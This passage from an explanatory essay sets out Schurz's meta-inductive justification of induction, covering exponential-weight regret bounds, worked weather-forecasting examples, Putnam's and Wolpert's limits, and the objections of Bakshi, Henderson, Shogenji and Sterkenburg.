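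The alternating weather that ruined the imitator does little harm to this strategy. When Dry and Wet are tied, the meta-inductivist predicts 0.5. When Wet is a point ahead, she leans towards rain and loses more than half a point, but she leans less each time because η is falling. Under absolute loss, she scores about 45 points in 100 days, while Dry and Wet each score 50.

### The guarantee

Schurz's theorem applies to every sequence of events, every finite pool and every convex loss between 0 and 1. After any number of rounds n, the meta-inductivist's success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

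1.78 √(ln m / n).

The meta-inductivist's possible shortfall against the best method shrinks towards zero as the number of predictions grows, so in the long run she does at least as well as the best method, even if the methods never stop overtaking each other.

In the short run the guarantee can be weak. After 20 rounds with three methods, the permitted shortfall is 0.42. A has a success rate of 0.8, so the theorem guarantees the meta-inductivist only 0.38. The permitted shortfall, 1.78 √(ln 3 / n), falls to 0.05 when n is 1.78² × ln 3 / 0.05², or about 1,400 rounds. Halving it takes four times as many rounds.

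Enlarging the pool weakens the guarantee only slowly, because the guarantee depends on the logarithm of the pool's size. The regret-based weights instead have a guarantee of √(m/n), which is slightly better for three methods but much worse for a hundred.

| Methods in the pool | Rounds needed, exponential weights | Rounds needed, regret-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 2,900 | 4,000 |
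| 100 | 5,800 | 40,000 |

The proof is short if η stays fixed. A method's summed score is n minus its summed loss, so weights of exp(−η × summed loss) have the same ratios as before and give the same predictions. Let W be the sum of these weights. Every weight is 1 before the first round, so W starts at m.

W is always at least the weight of the best method, so if that method's summed loss after n rounds is L*, W is at least exp(−ηL*).

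But W has to fall whenever the meta-inductivist does badly. Each round multiplies a method's weight by exp(−η × its loss), so it multiplies W by the weighted average of these factors. By an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's, this average is at most exp(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the weighted average of the methods' losses in that round. Convexity guarantees that the meta-inductivist's loss is no greater than a. So if her total loss after n rounds is L, then W is at most m × exp(−ηL + nη²/8).

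The lower limit on W cannot exceed the upper one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8.

The left-hand side is her regret. The first term on the right is large if she learns too slowly, and the second is large if she reacts too strongly to each round. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln m / n), which makes the two terms equal and limits her regret to √(n ln m / 2). For three methods and 1,400 rounds, that limit is about 28 points, or 0.02 per round.

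This is better than the 0.05 that Schurz's theorem guarantees after 1,400 rounds, because she has to know the length of the game in advance to choose this η. With that knowledge, she could get the shortfall down to 0.05 in 220 rounds. Without it, she has to keep adjusting η, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that her regret is then at most 2√(n ln m / 2) + √(ln m / 8), roughly twice the limit for a game of known length. Their bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after about 900 rounds. Schurz's formula is a simplified and slightly looser version of it.

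The proof would fail without convexity. Under a rule that deducts one point for any prediction more than 0.2 away from the event, for example, a meta-inductivist who hedges between Dry and Wet by predicting 0.5 loses a point every day. One of the two methods loses a point on at most half of the days, so her regret grows by at least half a point a day on average, however long she plays.

### What the worst case looks like

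All these figures are worst-case limits, and the worst case resembles a world where there is nothing to learn. Suppose a fair coin decides each day's weather, and the pool again contains Dry and Wet. Neither method has any skill, and every strategy averages about 500 points over 1,000 days under absolute loss. But one of the two methods usually finishes ahead by luck, and the leader's score averages about 513 points. The meta-inductivist's regret therefore averages about 13 points.

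Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, with two methods, no adversary can do more damage than this to a player who uses the best possible strategy. Gravin and colleagues found the corresponding adversary for three methods, in games that may end at random after any round. He always makes the second- and third-ranked methods disagree with the leader, and tosses a coin to decide which side is right. In both games, every method has the same expected score in every round. The adversary can increase the expected regret only when the leading methods are tied, so he makes ties as frequent as possible.

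They also show that exponential weights are not quite the best defence for small pools. With two or three methods, the best strategy is to follow each method with the probability that it would finish in the lead if this adversary set the remaining scores. For two methods and 1,000 rounds, exponential weights guarantee a regret of at most about 19 points if the player knows the length of the game, while the best strategy limits her average regret to about 13. This advantage disappears in long games with large pools, where no strategy has a better guarantee than √(n ln m / 2) for n rounds and m methods.

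Regret can be much smaller when one method is very good. If one of three methods is a clairvoyant who never errs, a meta-inductivist who fixes η at 1 will lose at most 1.74 points in total, however long the game lasts. She therefore almost matches the clairvoyant in the case that defeated Reichenbach's first version of the argument. But choosing that η without knowing that a clairvoyant is present is risky, because if the best method is mediocre, she could lose up to 58 per cent more than it does, plus 1.74 points. Schurz's choice of η adapts more slowly in friendly worlds but gives more protection in hostile ones. Experiments are needed to show how much regret it produces with real forecasters.

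### Logarithmic loss and Bayesian updating

Under some measures of loss, regret stops growing. Suppose each method assigns a probability to rain. Its logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. A method that assigns rain a probability of 0.8 loses 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. A method that assigns rain a probability of 0 has an infinite loss if it rains. Schurz's theorem does not cover these losses because they have no upper limit, but a different argument gives a stronger result.

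Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so summing a method's logarithmic losses over n days, changing the sign and taking the exponential gives the product of the probabilities the method assigned to each day's weather. That product is the probability it assigned to the whole record. With η = 1, exponential weighting uses this probability as the method's weight. This is Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, applied to methods that start with equal probabilities.

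Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day, another gives it 0.5, and it rains three days in a row. The first forecaster gave this sequence a probability of 0.8³, or 0.512, and the second gave it 0.5³, or 0.125. Their shares of the weight are now about 0.80 and 0.20, so the meta-inductivist gives rain on the fourth day a probability of 0.74. A Bayesian who initially trusted the two forecasters equally would do the same calculation.

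The probability that the meta-inductivist gave to the whole record is the average of the probabilities that the methods gave it, which is 0.3185 in the example. An average of m positive numbers is at least one mth of the largest, so her probability is at least the best method's divided by m. Taking logarithms shows that her summed loss exceeds the best method's by at most ln m. For three methods this limit is about 1.1, however long the game lasts. Her regret per round after n rounds is therefore at most ln(m)/n, which for three methods falls below 0.05 after 22 rounds. These 22 rounds aren't directly comparable with the 1,400 rounds above, because logarithmic loss is measured in a different unit.

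The methods need not start with equal weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that the meta-inductivist's regret relative to any method never exceeds minus the logarithm of that method's initial weight. A method that starts with one per cent of the weight can therefore never get more than 4.6 points ahead of the meta-inductivist, however many rounds there are.

Square loss has a similar limit of 2 ln m if η is 1/2. Square losses lie between 0 and 1, and with three methods the shortfall per round falls below 0.05 within 44 rounds. Absolute loss has no such limit, as can be seen when a fair coin decides the weather. Under square loss, a prediction of 0.5 loses 0.25 every day, while Dry and Wet each lose 0.5 a day on average, so the meta-inductivist gains more from hedging than the luckier method gains from its luck. Under absolute loss, a prediction of 0.5 loses 0.5 a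 day, the same as the other two on average, so hedging does not offset the luckier method's gain. Even in the alternating weather, the meta-inductivist would do better under square loss. She scored 45 points to their 50 under absolute loss, but the same predictions would score about 69 under square loss, while Dry and Wet would still score 50.

Square and logarithmic loss also reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. Someone who thinks that rain is 70 per cent likely expects to lose 0.21 under square loss if she says 0.7, and 0.30 if she says 1. Under absolute loss she expects to lose 0.42 if she says 0.7 but only 0.30 if she says 1, so she does better by exaggerating. Absolute loss, which Schurz calls the natural loss function, is therefore a poor choice for methods that predict probabilities.

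A Bayesian would usually treat the weights as probabilities that the hypotheses are true, but the proof doesn't depend on this interpretation. It holds even if every method in the pool is wrong about how the weather works, or if nothing governs the weather. A method with 99 per cent of the weight has done much better than the others in the pool, but it may still be a bad forecaster.

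## How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem limits the meta-inductivist's regret relative to the methods in her pool, whatever the world is like. It does not limit her regret relative to methods outside the pool, and a construction by Hilary Putnam shows that no theorem could.

### A world that defeats any given method

In 1963 Putnam, an American philosopher, criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build an inductive logic with formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of this kind. It should eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to run it.

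Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method meets both conditions. For any program that assigns a probability to rain each day, there is a possible sequence of weather in which it rains only on the days when that probability is below 0.5. A computer could generate this sequence by running the program and applying that rule. But the program never detects the pattern, because it never gives the actual weather a probability above 0.5.

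The weather that defeats a method may look ordinary. Suppose a diarist adds one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day to her records and uses the resulting frequency of wet days as her probability of rain. Suppose also that it rains whenever this probability is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise. Her probability is 1/2 on the first day, so it stays dry. It is 1/3 on the second day, so it rains, and 1/2 again on the third, so it stays dry. The weather alternates between dry and wet, which is easy to predict.

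A meta-inductivist whose pool contains only Dry and Wet also predicts alternating weather poorly. She does nearly as well as those two, as Schurz's theorem requires, but a method that predicts a change every day could be right every time. If she added that method to her pool, she would soon predict this weather well, but she would still do poorly on some other sequence.

Under absolute loss, the meta-inductivist scores at most half a point per round in any world built to defeat her. The theorem therefore implies that no method in her pool does much better there. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the best of them can have a success rate of at most 0.53 in such a world, so any method that does far better must be outside the pool.

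For this reason, Schurz (2008), in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*, claimed only that meta-induction is approximately optimal among accessible methods. He considers inaccessible methods irrelevant to what a person should believe, since she can't use them. This is convincing for a method nobody could have known about, but less so for one she could have found in an afternoon at a library. The theorem doesn't specify how long she should look.

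Any pool that a computer can average leaves out some method that a computer could run, so putting every computable method in the pool doesn't avoid the problem. Sterkenburg points out that these methods can be numbered, so each can have some positive starting weight, and under logarithmic loss the weighted average then has limited regret relative to each of them. But no computer can calculate this average. If one could, the weather built to defeat the average would also be computable, and some method in the pool would predict it perfectly. If that method started with a millionth of the weight, the average could never fall more than 13.8 points behind it. Yet the average would lose at least 0.69 points every day, so it would be further behind than that after 20 days.

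### Infinitely many methods

Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume’s Problem?*, objected that meta-induction no longer works when there are infinitely many alternative predictors. To see how the problem arises with a large finite pool, suppose a game lasts 20 days and the pool contains one method for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, or 1,048,576 methods. Each method predicts its own sequence regardless of what happens. Every day, among the methods with any given record, half predict wet and half predict dry, so the weighted average of the predictions is always 0.5. The meta-inductivist scores 10 points, while the method whose sequence comes true scores 20.

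In an infinite pool this can go on forever. Unequal starting weights partly help, as they did with the computable methods, because her regret relative to each method then has an upper limit. But no single limit holds for all the methods. At any time, the method with the best record may have started with so little weight that it still hardly affects her prediction.

Schurz replies that human minds are finite, so nobody can follow infinitely many forecasters at once. Computers have the same limit. This answers Arnold's objection for real forecasters, but a finite pool of them can still change.

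### When new methods keep arriving

Sterkenburg argues that Schurz's justification of induction needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of prediction methods. Meteorologists, for example, keep inventing new models, and a theorem about the models available in the first round does not cover those added later. *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (Schurz 2021), a reply to Arnold and Sterkenburg, extends the theorem to pools that grow without limit but more slowly than exponentially.

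The meta-inductivist needs a record for a new method before she can give it a weight, and the choice of record makes a large difference. Suppose the established methods have scored 800 points in 1,000 days. If a newcomer starts from zero and never makes a mistake, it needs another 4,000 days to catch up. If she compares success rates instead, one lucky first guess gives the newcomer a rate of 100 per cent. She can test a computer program on old data, but its designer may have seen those data, and a program that stores all the past weather has a perfect record on them whatever it predicts for tomorrow.

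She can avoid these problems by crediting the newcomer with her own score up to the day it arrives, as if it had been in the pool from the start and copied her predictions. A member that copies the average doesn't change it, so this doesn't affect her earlier predictions. If she knows that the pool will never exceed ten methods, she can use the formula for ten methods throughout, and the theorem then limits her regret relative to the newcomer from the day it arrives. But the limit still depends on the length of the whole game. If the newcomer arrives after 1,000 days, the theorem guarantees that she has fallen no more than 0.05 points a day behind it only after another 3,700 days, compared with 2,900 days for a method that was there from the start.

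If m(n) is the number of methods after n rounds, the permitted shortfall is proportional to √(ln m(n) / n), which goes to zero only if ln m(n) / n does. So the pool has to grow more slowly than every exponential function. A pool of 2ⁿ methods grows too fast, even though 2ⁿ becomes negligible compared with eⁿ, because ln(2ⁿ)/n always equals ln 2, or about 0.69. Such a pool can include one method for every possible sequence of n days, and if it does, the meta-inductivist's regret grows by half a point a day for ever.

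The table applies Schurz's limit for a fixed pool to pools of different sizes, in the slightly tighter form 1.77 √(ln m / n).

| Size of the pool | Permitted shortfall after 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten methods | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| One new method each round | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Growing by 1 per cent each round | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Doubling each round | No limit | No limit |

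People who invent methods are unlikely to break the condition, but philosophers can easily break it by describing methods that follow one forecaster until some future day and then switch to another. Goodman's strange predicates correspond to such methods. Even with two forecasters and exactly three switches in 1,000 days, there are more than 300 million such methods.

Schurz shows that a variant of his strategy can track only the original forecasters, rather than all these combinations, and still do as well in the long run as any combination whose number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. He also allows infinite pools in which many methods have made the same predictions so far, if the number of groups with different predictions grows less than linearly. These results concern total scores, so they do not show that a combined method due to switch tomorrow will be wrong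 tomorrow.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that all learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible world has the same weight. This no-free-lunch theorem appears to rule out an optimal method.

A three-day game is short enough to check by hand. Repeat and Reverse both predict a dry first day. After that, Repeat predicts the same weather as the day before, and Reverse predicts the opposite. The meta-inductivist has both methods in her pool and uses Schurz's exponential weights. The table gives their scores under absolute loss, with D for a dry day and W for a wet one.

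| Weather | Repeat | Reverse | Meta-inductivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| DDW | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| DWD | 1 | 3 | 2.3 |
| DWW | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| WDD | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| WDW | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |
| WWD | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| WWW | 2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The averages agree because, whatever has happened so far, the next day is wet in half of the remaining sequences and dry in the other half. A prediction of p scores p in one case and 1 − p in the other, so its average score is one half for every p.

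This calculation depends on how loss is measured. Under square loss, hedging raises the average score, so the meta-inductivist would average about 1.9 points, while Repeat and Reverse would still average 1.5 each. But someone who predicted 0.5 every day and never learned anything would average 2.25.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, argues that giving every sequence the same weight is a strong assumption. Anyone who makes it can't learn from experience. After 1,000 wet days, as many sequences continue with a dry day as with a wet one, so they still give rain a probability of one half. Other weightings can favour some methods over others. Suppose that zero, one, two and three wet days are equally likely, so that DDD and WWW each have a probability of 1/4. Repeat then averages 1.8 points and Reverse 1.2. Wolpert accused Schurz of relying on a weighting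 of this kind, which he said conflicts with statistical physics. Schurz denies that he relies on it, and his theorem needs no probabilities for sequences.

Wolpert also denied that his result requires equal probabilities for all sequences. Schurz quotes him as saying that one can instead average over every possible way of assigning probabilities to the sequences, and the methods still do equally well. Schurz replies that this makes the same assumption about the probability assignments instead of the sequences. In his example, if all chances of rain between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average chance is 1/2.

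The illustration doesn't extend to longer sequences. If a single unknown chance of rain applies to every day, two wet days in a row have an average probability of 1/3, not 1/4, and someone who has seen one wet day should give the next a 2/3 chance of rain. But Schurz is still right about Wolpert's average, which covers every way of spreading probability over whole sequences. That collection as a whole favours no sequence over another, so each has the same average probability.

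The two theorems are compatible because Wolpert's is about the bottom row of the table and Schurz's is about all the other rows. In each of those, the meta-inductivist is within about 0.7 points of the better method, while Repeat and Reverse each fall two points behind in some rows. In exchange, she scores less than Repeat when the weather never changes and less than Reverse when it alternates. Wolpert has shown that, under absolute loss, nobody can claim a higher average score for her without assuming that some sequences are more likely than others, but Schurz has shown that she can limit her regret without that assumption. Neither theorem shows whether she should care more about her average score or her largest possible regret.

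For infinitely long games, Schurz adds that equal weights give zero probability to all the worlds in which meta-induction does better than the methods it improves on. Almost all the remaining sequences resemble tosses of a fair coin, and in them every method is right about half the time. But there are uncountably many worlds with something to learn, and he sees no reason to dismiss them in advance.

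Wolpert also imagined a contest between a meta-inductivist and a rival who uses the same pool in the opposite way. For every assignment of probabilities on which the meta-inductivist does well, there is another on which the rival does equally well. Schurz accepts this but points out that the meta-inductivist in this contest can't see the rival's predictions. If she could, she would add the rival to her pool and catch up in any world where the rival was the best method.

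### Answers that cannot be averaged

A jury can't return a verdict of 0.77 guilty. A philosopher asked whether the man with the stopped clock knows the time may also have to answer yes or no. We assume for now that someone later reveals the right answer. With only two possible answers, an adversary can make any predictable strategy wrong every time. Schurz considers two remedies.

One option is for the meta-inductivist to predict at random, choosing yes with a probability equal to the total weight of the methods that predict yes. If method A has 0.925 of the weight and predicts yes, and all the others predict no, she predicts yes with probability 0.925. Her expected loss is then exactly the weighted average of the methods' losses, so the proof no longer needs convexity, and the theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1 with the same limit on her shortfall.

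But the limit now applies to her expected score, and her actual success rate may be lower through bad luck, typically by up to 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. The outcome must also be independent of her random choice. The limit holds even if an adversary knows the probabilities she uses, but if he sees her answer before fixing the outcome, he can make her wrong every time. This hardly matters for a weather forecaster, because the rain does not depend on her random choice. Schurz nevertheless considers the restriction unacceptable in an answer to Hume, which has to cover every possible world.

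His own remedy is a group of meta-inductivists who divide the answers among themselves. If the weights favour yes by 0.77 to 0.23, eight members of a group of ten say yes and two say no. The group's average score is close to what one person would get by predicting 0.77. With ten members, rounding changes that average by at most 0.05 per round, and larger groups can come closer. The method works for every measure of loss, even against an adversary who sees all the answers in advance.

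However, the guarantee covers only the group's average. The adversary can make one member wrong every time, and the group will still do about as well as the best method in the pool. A farming cooperative that shares its harvest could accept this. But the guarantee doesn't protect a farmer working alone, who could imagine nine colleagues but would still have to choose which of the ten predictions to act on.

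### Optimal strategies and bad pools

Other strategies may do as well as an optimal one. Schurz says that one strategy dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one possible world. In the long run, attractivity-weighted meta-induction dominates every method that ignores other methods, and every strategy that copies one favourite at a time.

Meta-induction with exponential weights also dominates the strategy of using success rates as weights. Suppose two methods give yes-or-no predictions and are right 80 and 60 per cent of the time. Weights in the ratio of 80 to 60 give the better method only four sevenths of the total weight, however long the game lasts, so the weighted average of their predictions has a success rate of about 0.71 under absolute loss. Exponential weights move almost entirely to the better method, so the meta-inductivist's success rate approaches 0.8.

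Attractivity-weighted meta-induction does not dominate every other weighting. The regret-based and exponential versions both match the best method in the long run, and either may do better than the other in a short game. Reichenbach's straight rule faces a similar but more serious problem, because many other rules converge to the same frequency. Someone who follows an astrologer for a billion rounds before switching to exponential weights may also match the best method eventually, but the short-run limit on regret excludes her strategy because in some worlds she will exceed it by a wide margin. The limit doesn't determine exactly how fast the weights should change, though, and after 20 rounds with three methods it is so loose that very different predictions would satisfy it.

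People who think they know what kind of world they live in can act on that belief and keep the guarantee. Schurz advises them to add the method that suits such a world to the pool. Going from ten methods to eleven raises the permitted shortfall by only about 2 per cent. The new method soon gets most of the weight if they are right, and they still do about as well as the best of the other methods if they are wrong.

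Meta-induction is limited by the methods in its pool. If the tipsters in a series of four-horse races are right 12, 10 and 9 per cent of the time, a meta-inductivist who picks one of their tips at random, with probabilities set by the tipsters' weights, will approach a success rate of 12 per cent. Schurz therefore recommends applying meta-induction on top of one's other methods, and thinks it always reasonable to look for better ones.

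Even these tipsters would be useful to someone who noticed how bad they are. The best tipster's horse loses 88 per cent of the time, so a gambler who picked at random among the other three horses would win about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent from blind guessing. The meta-inductivist would do as well only if somebody had put that strategy in her pool.

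## From the guarantee to trust in a particular method

The theorem recommends averaging forecasts, but most people want to know which forecaster to trust. Hume's question was about ordinary induction, which plays no part in the theorem. To connect the two, Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, adds a premise from experience. His argument comes to this:

1. Meta-induction is optimal among the methods a person can consult, so she is justified in using it.
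2. So far, object-induction has predicted better than every non-inductive method she can consult.
3. So she is now justified in favouring object-induction.

Black also argued from induction's good record to its future use, but that step itself relied on induction. Schurz makes the step by meta-induction, which the first premise justifies by mathematics alone, so experience is needed only to establish the record. Salmon's parody no longer works, because there is no matching theorem for a strategy that favours the methods with the worst records. In a town where it always rains, such a strategy would keep favouring whoever predicts dry weather.

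A sceptic might still ask what justifies meta-induction over other ways of choosing methods, and then what justifies that answer, and so on. Schurz stops this regress by including rival meta-inductive strategies in the pool, so the theorem covers them too.

### Whose record is it?

The second premise gets much less attention than the first. Bakshi notes that Schurz gives it less than two pages of a 372-page book. Schurz's evidence for it is that in many fields some inductive method has clearly done better than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse has not happened in any field.

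The philosopher Brian Pitts objected that many religious believers also reason from track records, trusting prophecy because they think earlier prophecies came true. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, agrees that many of them reason this way, and that prophecy would deserve weight if it had a good record. But he thinks the reports of its successes rest on hearsay and wishful thinking. The theorem cannot settle this dispute, because it assumes that everyone accepts the same scores. People who keep different records will trust different methods, whether or not induction is one of them.

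Bakshi raises a more basic difficulty, the identification problem. Nobody can check the record of object-induction without knowing which predictions belong to it. Induction works well for predicting sunrises and the mass of the next electron, but has been little help with stock prices. A defender could look only at the fields where induction works, but she would still have to say which of the methods people use there is induction.

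Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn hoped to fill this gap with John Norton's material theory of induction. Norton thinks an inductive inference is good if facts about its particular subject warrant it, and that there is no universal rule of induction. Bakshi replies that the two theories conflict. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory this was a good inference from the start, because a known principle about crystals supported it. A meta-inductivist would have had no reason to favour it at the time, because it did not yet have a better record than its rivals. Schurz also relies on the limits of human minds to keep the pool of methods finite, whereas for Norton an inference would be good or bad even if there were no people to make it.

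These conflicts show that the theories can differ on which inferences to trust. A historian could still use Norton's theory to compile a list of inductive inferences, including Curie's, and count how many turned out well. Sterkenburg suggests the simpler approach of treating science as a single method competing with horoscopes and demagogues. People can recognise science without being able to define it, and the argument relies only on its past success.

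The identification problem mainly affects the defence of induction. A farmer comparing three named forecasters only has to know who made each prediction. The problem would return if the competitors were schools of thought, because someone would have to decide which works belong to which school before scoring them.

### A leader without a majority

Even if science has the best record, the meta-inductivist may not predict what scientists predict. Suppose her pool contains one meteorologist and a hundred astrologers. After 100 days the meteorologist has scored 80 points and each astrologer has scored 75. With Schurz's exponential weights, the meteorologist has about 20 times as much weight as any one astrologer, but the astrologers together have 83 per cent of the total weight. If the meteorologist predicts rain and the astrologers all predict a dry day, her prediction is 0.17, on a scale where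 0 is dry and 1 is rain.

Because of cases like this, Sterkenburg thinks the second premise has to be much stronger. Object-induction must be so far ahead that the weighted average nearly matches its prediction. In the example, the meteorologist would need a lead of about 12.5 points to have 95 per cent of the weight. If everyone's success rate stayed the same, he would reach that share after about 620 days. A lead this large would also remove most of the doubt about which weights to use, since every optimal strategy would make nearly the same prediction. Sterkenburg leaves open whether science has been that successful.

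The answer also depends on how the meta-inductivist counts her advisers. If the hundred astrologers all copy one almanac, she could count them as a single method. The same scores would then give the meteorologist 76 per cent of the weight, and the meta-inductivist would predict 0.76 instead of 0.17. The theorem holds for both ways of counting, so it doesn't help her choose between them. This matters whenever people choose by track record and some views have more spokesmen than others.

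Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argues that even an overwhelming lead would not be enough. On her reconstruction, the argument also needs the premise that anyone justified in using one method is justified in using another that gives approximately the same result. She rejects this premise. A coin toss might agree with a careful scientific forecast by luck, but that wouldn't justify forecasting by coin toss.

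She allows that justification can pass between methods when we have good reason to expect them to agree, for example when one is a rougher version of the other. But meta-induction does well by exploiting the successes of methods like object-induction, while object-induction does well, if it does, because the world is regular. So any justification that passes between them goes from object-induction to meta-induction, the opposite of the direction Schurz needs. Henderson concludes that his argument does not support object-induction even for a single prediction.

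In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, Schurz (2023) agrees that her premise is too strong to be plausible but replies that his argument needs only a much weaker one.

Unlike agreement with the coin, the meta-inductivist's agreement with the meteorologist isn't luck. She calculates her weights before anyone makes the next forecast, so if he has 99 per cent of the weight, she knows that her prediction will be close to his, whatever he predicts. But Henderson is right that the meteorologist's method has not acquired a justification of its own. Her reason for following him is that her weights favour him, and she would lose that reason if she stopped keeping records. The same is true of anyone who adopts a method because of its record.

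### Methods that agree until tomorrow

Suppose it has rained in a town on each of the last 100 days. Induction predicted rain every time and predicts it again for tomorrow. Another method, Switch, also predicted rain on all 100 days, but it predicts dry weather from tomorrow on. Both methods have 100 points, so a meta-inductivist with only these two in her pool gives them equal weight and predicts 0.5, as if she had never seen any rain.

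For every future day, there is a method that has agreed with induction so far and will first disagree with it on that day. All these methods have the same record as induction, so we can't pick out induction by its record. Bakshi calls this the indetermination problem. It is Goodman's riddle about things that are "green until next year and blue afterwards", applied to methods instead of colours. Bakshi concludes that meta-induction doesn't justify following induction even for now. At most, it justifies following some method with that record.

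Tomoji Shogenji had used the same riddle to argue that Schurz's project has two tensions. One is between meta-induction and ordinary practice, because people who expect the next raven to be black do not average rival forecasts. Schurz replies that people do something similar when two doctors disagree, and that scientists do so when they combine studies in a meta-analysis.

The other tension comes from Schurz's own sceptical arguments. He uses Goodman's riddle, and the possibility that all sequences of events are equally likely, to show that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable. Shogenji thought these arguments also cast doubt on the claim that induction has the best record. He argued that any answer to them would defend induction directly, making meta-induction unnecessary.

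Shogenji answered the riddle by arguing that it would be arbitrary to include Switch in the pool but leave out similar methods that switch later. Suppose the pool contains induction and a hundred methods that each switch once, the first tomorrow, the second the day after, and so on. Only one of the 101 methods predicts a dry day tomorrow, so the weighted average is 0.99. But as Schurz points out, this works only for methods that switch once. If methods can switch back and forth in any pattern over the next ten days, there are 1,024 of them, including induction. Half predict rain tomorrow and half predict a dry day, so the average is 0.5 again.

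To represent the possibility that all sequences are equally likely, Shogenji imagined one method for each sequence, which predicts that sequence whatever happens. He treated these methods as a single method that always predicts 0.5, which induction easily beats in a regular world. Schurz objects that real pools are finite, and that a random selection of these methods would almost certainly have poor records. In the rainy town, the best of a thousand such methods would typically have been right on about 66 of the 100 days. Schurz also denies that Shogenji has found a direct defence of induction, because there are sequences on which induction is always wrong and a constant prediction of 0.5 does better.

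Shogenji's complaint that meta-induction is unnecessary applies only to the defence of induction. Someone choosing between two forecasters would still need a way to weigh their records. Goodman's riddle is a problem for that choice as well as for the defence of induction.

Schurz has two replies to the riddle. The first is that his claim about records concerns methods people have actually used, such as astrology and soothsaying. Nobody has used Switch, so it has no record. But he admits that someone could add it to the pool and work out how it would have done. Giving Switch the meta-inductivist's own past score would not help, because if she has been following induction in this town, her score is also perfect.

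His main reply uses the variant of his strategy that keeps records only for basic methods, not for combinations of them. Switch has no record because it combines two methods, induction up to today and the opposite of induction from tomorrow. Induction has 100 points and its opposite has none, so the meta-inductivist is almost certain of rain.

However, this depends on treating induction as basic. Someone else could treat Switch and its opposite as basic. The opposite has been wrong every day and predicts rain from tomorrow. For her, induction is the combined method, because it follows Switch up to today and the opposite from tomorrow. Switch has 100 points and its opposite has none, so she is almost certain of a dry day. The two women have seen the same weather and use the same strategy, but they treat different methods as basic.

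Schurz needs a reason to prefer the first woman's list. He has assumed, following Carnap, that people describe events in purely qualitative terms, which rules out words that mention a date. Sterkenburg calls this a weak response, since Goodman had already criticised it. Schurz has also appealed to simplicity, measured roughly by the length of the shortest computer program for a method. Bakshi replies that preferring simple methods is itself an inductive assumption, because anyone who leaves Switch out of the pool for being complicated is assuming that it will not predict the weather perfectly.

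There is a practical case for preferring simple methods, because nobody can keep track of every method and most have to be left out. But the need to save effort gives no reason to expect rain. Bakshi seems right that the meta-inductivist's confidence about tomorrow comes from her choice of the pool of methods as well as from the record.

Most people can ignore this when they compare weather forecasters, because they agree about which methods are too strange to consider. But two philosophical methods could give the same verdict on every puzzle tried so far, including the stopped clock, and different verdicts on the next one. Their records would be equal, and philosophers might not agree about which method was too strange to consider.

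### Using a method and believing it

A person can be justified in using a method without being justified in believing what it predicts. If the best available method for yes-or-no questions is only slightly better than guessing, Schurz would still use it but would suspend judgement about whether its answers are true.

Schurz therefore applies meta-induction to probabilities. Suppose it costs a farmer £30 to cover his hay, and rain would do £100 of damage to uncovered hay. Covering it is worthwhile if the probability of rain is above 0.3. If the weighted average of the available forecasts is 0.4, Schurz thinks the farmer should adopt 0.4 as his degree of belief and cover the hay. The farmer can't avoid acting as if rain had some probability, and Schurz holds that people's beliefs should match those implicit in their actions.

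This partly answers BonJour, because the farmer can use it to decide how much to spend on his hay. But if all the forecasters are inaccurate, 0.4 may still be far from the frequency of rain on days like this one. The principle also applies only to people who have to act, so it gives a historian no reason to take a view on a question she can leave open.

It also does not cover everything a successful forecaster believes. Someone who uses Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be has a reason to accept the predicted position, but Schurz says she need not believe in gravitational forces. A good record of predictions supports further predictions, but the theory behind them needs a different kind of argument.

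### How far ahead the support reaches

Sterkenburg's other qualification is that the argument supports following object-induction for now, but not a policy of always following it. A method that has led so far may lose its lead, though a large lead gives some protection. If the meteorologist and the hundred astrologers keep up their success rates for 1,000 days, he will be 50 points ahead. Even if he were then wrong every day and the astrologers were always right, he would keep at least 95 per cent of the weight for another ten days. After that, his share would fall quickly.

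This limit applies to any method chosen by its track record. Sterkenburg nevertheless thinks the argument comes "remarkably close" to a justification of induction, because people mainly want to know whether to follow science or its rivals now.

Schurz finds two complaints in the phrase "for now". The first is that new evidence could change the verdict, which he accepts, pointing out that the same is true of every scientific theory. The second, which he takes more seriously, is that a good record supports only a prediction about the next event and not a generalisation about later ones.

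His answer is to have the methods predict further ahead. The theorem applies to forecasts 50 days or a year ahead, as long as every method is given the same tasks. Nobody has to wait for the results, because the methods can also "predict" past events that were not used to design them. Scientists can test methods this way on ice ages, which come about 100,000 years apart.

A referee objected that people know about the distant past only by induction. Scientists infer ancient temperatures from oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice, for example. Schurz replies that scientists can work in stages. They first support the link between isotopes and temperature by how well it has held in present-day observations, and then use that link to score methods that predict the climate.

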